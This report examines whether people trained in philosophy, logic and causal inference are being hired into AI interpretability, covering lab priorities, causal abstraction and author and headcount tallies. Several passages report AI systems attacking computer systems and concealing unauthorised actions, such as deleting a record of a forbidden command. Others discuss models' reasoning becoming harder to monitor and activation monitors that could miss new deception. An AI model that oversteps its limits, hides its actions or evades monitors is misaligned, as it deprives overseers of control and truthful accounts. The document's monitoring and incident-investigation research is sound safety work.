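AI has also changed what Timaeus looks for when hiring. It uses AI assistants to do theoretical calculations, run experiments and write code, and finds that checking this work now takes more effort than doing it, so it favours people who can supervise AI much as a professor supervises graduate students. This might help people trained in logic, who are used to finding the step where a proof fails, but AI might also reduce the number of theorists an organisation needs. The proofs in the general theory of causal abstraction are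 mostly short and use standard techniques, so AI could take over much of that work. Choosing the right definitions was harder, as shown by the flaws that successive papers found in earlier ones.

Timaeus was starting a programme for tenured academics and other senior researchers who want to contribute while keeping their jobs. A philosophy professor like Icard could take part without leaving his department for a year.

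MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, comes closest to asking for philosophers. One of its theory streams is on agent foundations, the study of what it would mean for a system to reason and act well. The stream covers when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and its mentor judges applicants' fit mainly by their philosophical ability. But MATS offers a fellowship rather than a permanent job, and the stream doesn't cover the insides of neural networks.

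The Goodfire and Timaeus adverts do not mention causal abstraction, logic or philosophy. The MATS stream mentions philosophy but is about a different topic. This is a small sample, and other employers may well have advertised for people with these backgrounds.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind turn to practical work

The large laboratories have changed what they want from interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic's team published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that the team previously aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It would split a network into parts that people could interpret, then describe how those parts work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

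One reason is that full understanding has proved difficult. Another is that models have started to cause problems that need explaining now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what led it to act that way.

Safety teams also rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It has had some success with tools that translate activations into ordinary text and already runs monitors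 based on them, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main protection.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven co-authors describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell when someone is testing it, in which simple methods had been useful without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

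Nanda and Geiger had already worked together on a 2023 paper about how language models represent sentiment. Wu's page doesn't name Wu's team at Google DeepMind, but Wu arrived after this change of direction.

### Whether they will still want formal theory

A manager who needed results within 18 months would have had little reason to pay for much of the work behind causal abstraction. Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformation in 2017, with no mention of language models, and the Stanford group first used this line of theory to test neural networks in 2021. University departments and research institutes paid for the work and may continue to, but their funding doesn't create jobs for logicians in interpretability teams.

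Monitoring also needs less theory than explanation. A monitor has to detect that a model is probably about to do something wrong, and a probe can do this without identifying the cause. Suppose a pattern of activations appears in 95 percent of cases in which a model hides an error, and hardly ever otherwise. A safety team could use the pattern to raise an alarm even if changing it had no effect on the model. Most work on causal abstraction is about the difference between such a pattern and one the model uses.

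The word "interpretability" can hide this difference. In lecture slides, Geiger distinguishes a broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability from a narrow one. The broad definition covers any research that describes a model's internals, while the narrow one covers only understanding networks through their causal mechanisms. Research on monitors fits the broad definition but often not the narrow one. Laboratories could therefore hire many more interpretability researchers without needing more people who know about causal models.

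The case for continued demand is stronger when it comes to investigating incidents. Suppose that an agent runs a forbidden command and then deletes the record of it. Investigators suspect that it deleted the record because it recognised that the command was forbidden. They could test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the model on the original instructions, which forbid the command. This is the base run.
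2. Run it on the same instructions with the command allowed. This is the source run.
3. Find a direction in the activations that seems to carry whether the command is forbidden.
4. Copy the value along that direction from the source run into the base run.
5. See whether the model still deletes the record.

If the model now leaves the record alone, the explanation has some support. But the direction could be a parasite feature, in which case the investigators would report a false cause and the company might retrain the model to fix something that had nothing to do with the incident. Causal abstraction researchers and their critics developed checks for such errors. These checks matter more when a company acts on the answer.

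Monitors can also fail for reasons that causal research helps identify. A monitor that relies on a mere correlate of deception, as the probes for beliefs relied on correlates of truth, could work well in tests but miss a new kind of deception. Knowing which activations a model uses gives a better reason than a correlation does to expect a monitor to work in new circumstances, though it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will.

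Researchers who give up on fully explaining a network can still use causal abstraction, because the theory has never required a full explanation. The Alpaca study, for example, covered only one question about prices. Along with the work on monitoring, Lindsey's account includes new research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Causal abstraction gives researchers a way to test whether such a description is correct.

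Outside assessment could add to the demand for these researchers. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include a process for settling disputes and rules on publication. If Goodfire concluded that a model was concealing something and OpenAI disagreed, the two would need to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Philosophers and causal-inference researchers have worked on that problem for years. But one or two people could give Goodfire the advice it needs, and it already has Geiger and Icard.

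## How many formally trained people the work has absorbed

Nobody seems to have published a count of the philosophers, logicians and causal-inference researchers who have gone into neural network interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the nearest figure, 10 to 30 full-time equivalents working on causal abstraction (two people working half-time count as one). The review names some of these people but doesn't give their degrees.

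One can make a small count by taking the main papers on causal abstraction and checking public records for what each author studied and where each now works. This count is a minimum, because others with the same training may work on interpretability without having written any of these papers.

The papers have nineteen authors between them. Eleven wrote the 2025 theory paper, which lists four of them at Geiger's non-profit group and seven at Stanford. The 2018 and 2019 definitions add Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt. The three early studies of interchange interventions add Kyle Richardson, Hanson Lu, Josh Rozner and Elisa Kreiss. The first two papers on distributed alignment search (DAS) add no one new, and the 2025 philosophy paper adds Jacqueline Harding.

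As before, people count as "formally trained" if they have a research degree in philosophy or logic, or a doctorate on logic or causal inference. They count as "absorbed" if they have taken a paid job mainly in interpretability. Doctoral study counts as training rather than a paid job, even if the student receives a stipend.

### Co-authors from Stanford and Geiger's group

Amir Zur worked on the theory of causal abstraction before becoming a data scientist at Microsoft in August 2024, working on interactive and explainable agents. Zur's 2023 honours thesis in linguistics at Stanford was about using causal abstraction to make language models more interpretable, less biased and more accessible. In Geiger's group, Zur researched how language models make decisions while generating text.

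Zur doesn't count as absorbed, because an explainable agent might give users reasons for its actions without anyone looking inside the network. The case is borderline, and Zur also co-authored the interpretability benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and others published in 2025.

Jing Huang studied at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and worked at Google Research before starting a doctorate in Stanford's natural language processing group. Huang's advisers are Christopher Potts and Diyi Yang. Huang studies why some networks generalise well, usually by examining the causal mechanisms that connect a model's behaviour, internal representations and training data. Huang has also worked on how language models memorise text word for word. These details don't indicate a degree in philosophy or logic.

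The public record on the other co-authors is mostly papers. ML Anthology lists a 2024 workshop paper by Sonakshi Chauhan and Geiger on how a small language model trained on logical reasoning gathers information at punctuation marks, but testing a model on a logic task doesn't require a degree in logic. Aryaman Arora worked with Zhengxuan Wu on *AxBench* and on a method for adapting language models by changing their internal representations. Lu co-wrote the 2021 study that compared BERT with an older network, and worked with Rozner and Kreiss on interchange intervention training. Maheep Chaudhary worked on the theory paper while at Geiger's group.

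### The nineteen authors

In the table, "separate" means a person's known training is in linguistics or Symbolic Systems. "Not checked" means the question is open, and a public record may well exist. The last column gives the date of the evidence about a person's post or affiliation.

| Person | Field of highest degree | Formally trained | Employer or last known affiliation | Absorbed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
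| Atticus Geiger | Linguistics | Separate | Goodfire | Yes | 2026 |
| Duligur Ibeling | Computer science (thesis on the logic of causality) | Yes | Stanford, postdoc in philosophy | No | Undated |
| Amir Zur | Not checked (honours thesis in linguistics) | Separate | Microsoft | No | November 2025 |
| Maheep Chaudhary | Not checked | Not checked | Geiger's group | Not checked | May 2025 |
| Sonakshi Chauhan | Not checked | Not checked | Geiger's group | Not checked | May 2025 |
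| Jing Huang | Not checked | Not checked | Stanford, doctoral student | No | October 2025 |
| Aryaman Arora | Not checked | Not checked | Stanford | Not checked | May 2025 |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Computer science (master's in Symbolic Systems) | Separate | Google DeepMind | Yes | August 2026 |
| Noah Goodman | Not checked | Not checked | Stanford | Not checked | May 2025 |
| Christopher Potts | Linguistics | Separate | Stanford, professor | No | October 2025 |
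| Thomas Icard | Philosophy or logic (inferred) | Yes | Stanford, professor; at Goodfire for a year | For a year | 2026–27 |
| Sander Beckers | Computer science (thesis on causation) | Yes | University College London | No | 2025 |
| Joseph Halpern | Mathematics | Unclear | Died in February 2026 | No | February 2026 |
| Frederick Eberhardt | Logic, Computation and Methodology | Yes | Caltech, professor | No | 2025 |
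| Kyle Richardson | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Hanson Lu | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Josh Rozner | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Elisa Kreiss | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Jacqueline Harding | Logic (master's) | Yes | Stanford, doctoral student | No | December 2023 |

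At least five of the nineteen are formally trained: Beckers, Eberhardt, Harding, Ibeling and Icard. Icard's training is inferred from publications. None of the five is known to have a permanent post in interpretability, though Icard has a temporary one. Ibeling's postdoctoral post isn't counted as one because it is in a philosophy department, in a centre for logic.

The totals depend on which degrees count and on whether a one-year visit does:

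| Who counts | Trained contributors | In permanent interpretability posts | In temporary interpretability posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, logic and causal inference | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, leaving out one-year visits | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also linguistics and Symbolic Systems | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, leaving out one-year visits | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Geiger and Wu are the two people in permanent posts, assuming their contracts are open-ended, as company jobs usually are. The other two people the wider definition adds are Potts and Zur.

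The counts depend most on how Geiger is classified. Geiger's doctorate is in linguistics but included research on causal models. If it is treated as a doctorate in causal inference, the number of trained contributors rises to six and the number in permanent posts from zero to one.

The count is meant to find out whether people who learned philosophy, logic or causal inference for other reasons later moved into interpretability. That is a good reason not to count Geiger's doctorate as prior training, since it already involved applying causal models to neural networks. If a thesis on causal abstraction in neural networks counted, everyone who finished one and got a job in the field would count as a success for formal training. Huang's doctorate would raise the same problem.

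Zero is also a weak minimum, since no count can be lower. The true figure could be as high as eleven if all nine people with unchecked training turned out to be formally trained and to have permanent interpretability jobs, and if Ibeling and Harding had found such jobs since their last known posts. That is very unlikely, but a true figure of one or two would not be surprising.

### People the count misses

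The choice of papers favours Stanford. At least twelve of the nineteen were at Stanford or in Geiger's group when they worked on these papers. Geiger's 20 publications on ML Anthology have 86 other authors, 73 of whom are not among the nineteen. Many of the 73 co-wrote only the benchmark or *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which both have long author lists, but they also include the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who wrote a 2025 paper with Geiger and Yiwei Wu about how networks learn to keep track of variables in simple programs.

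Starting with the causal-inference groups would add more trained people, such as Krzysztof Chalupka and Elias Bareinboim, but neither is known to have a job in interpretability. David Reber, the doctoral student at Chicago, is more likely to change the result because he would count as absorbed if he took a job in the field.

Author lists also miss people who don't publish, or who publish on something else. Ben Levinstein, one of the philosophers who criticised the belief probes, appears in Arb Research's list of names at Anthropic. The list doesn't give Levinstein's team, and some of Anthropic's safety teams work on other subjects, such as model character and AI welfare. Levinstein might belong in the count, or might have moved from philosophy into a different part of AI safety.

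Personal pages go out of date, which can make the count too high or too low. A November 2025 copy of Zur's page lists no news after September 2024, so Zur may have changed jobs since. Harding's CV is three years old, so Harding may have finished the doctorate and found a job.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because these nineteen people wrote some of the best-known papers on causal abstraction, and companies that want such expertise are more likely to approach them than an unknown logician. The share working in interpretability is probably much smaller among all recent logic PhDs.

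Icard's students give some idea of how many philosophers close to the work do not join it. Of his eight recent or current doctoral students, six are wholly or partly in philosophy, and only one of those six, Harding, is among the nineteen authors. The other two students among the authors, Geiger and Ibeling, took their doctorates in linguistics and computer science. Some of the remaining students may have gone into AI by another route.

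### How many people work on interpretability

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety research in September 2025, across 67 active organisations. It is the best recent estimate that lists its figures by organisation. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made a self-described intuitive guess.

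The author also gave each organisation a single category. Ten are under interpretability, and their figures add up to 122:

| Organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Five others, with 2 to 5 each | 18 |

The true number could be well above or below this. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although the company has many other safety teams. It excludes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the best known, because all 30 people at DeepMind are listed under miscellaneous research. It also leaves out academics who study interpretability but don't belong to a listed group.

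Some figures were also too low or soon became so. A commenter on the analysis thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Timaeus, listed at 8 in the table, had about 20 people in spring 2026, and Goodfire had grown from 29 to an estimated 39 by early that year.

Another reader noticed that the new analysis had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true present total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated, or about 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that the past figures were higher because the new analysis included more organisations and assumed that each had always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 people from its founding in 2010. This assumption inflates the past figures, so the analysis probably understates how fast the field has grown. At the estimated growth rate of 21 percent a year,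 604 people would have become about 730 by September 2026, and the 122 in interpretability about 150.

Arb Research instead divided the field into lines of research. Its review covers the year to 30 November 2025, and gives these estimates for three approaches to interpretability:

| Approach | Papers listed | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | 3 | 10–30 |
| Reverse-engineering a network's components | 33 | 100–200 |
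| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 44 | 50–100 |

The approaches overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Geiger, for example, appears under the first two. The review's staff estimates are also rough. Its writers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the field. They spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and asked 50 researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. *Methodology*, the page that explains how they collected and sorted papers, gives no procedure for estimating staff.

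Only three of the nineteen authors have interpretability positions. This is consistent with an estimate of 10 to 30 people working on causal abstraction, because that range can include doctoral students, professors who spend part of their time on the subject, and researchers outside the Stanford group.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability accounts for 34.9 percent of AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 (761 of 2,182), compared with about 20 percent of the staff in the 2025 analysis. Applying the larger share to 604 people would give about 210 in interpretability. But many people who write these papers work at universities that the staff analysis leaves out, and some kinds of safety work produce few papers.

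The definition of safety work makes an even bigger difference. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model after looking at its outputs to improve its behaviour. That would be most of the 604 people in the other estimate. Post-training teams, which refine a model after its main training, do this work at most laboratories. The other estimate seems to leave most of them out, and it counts only 15 people at OpenAI.

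The numbers are small compared with the industry by any of these definitions. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large companies it compares. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

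Geiger and Wu together equal less than 2 percent of the 122 people in interpretability, and adding Icard would bring the figure to about 2.5 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Wu's employer is not one of the ten organisations and nobody has checked what the other people studied, who could include several philosophers or logicians. Ten in permanent posts would be about 8 percent of the 122, so a few more would matter in a field this small.
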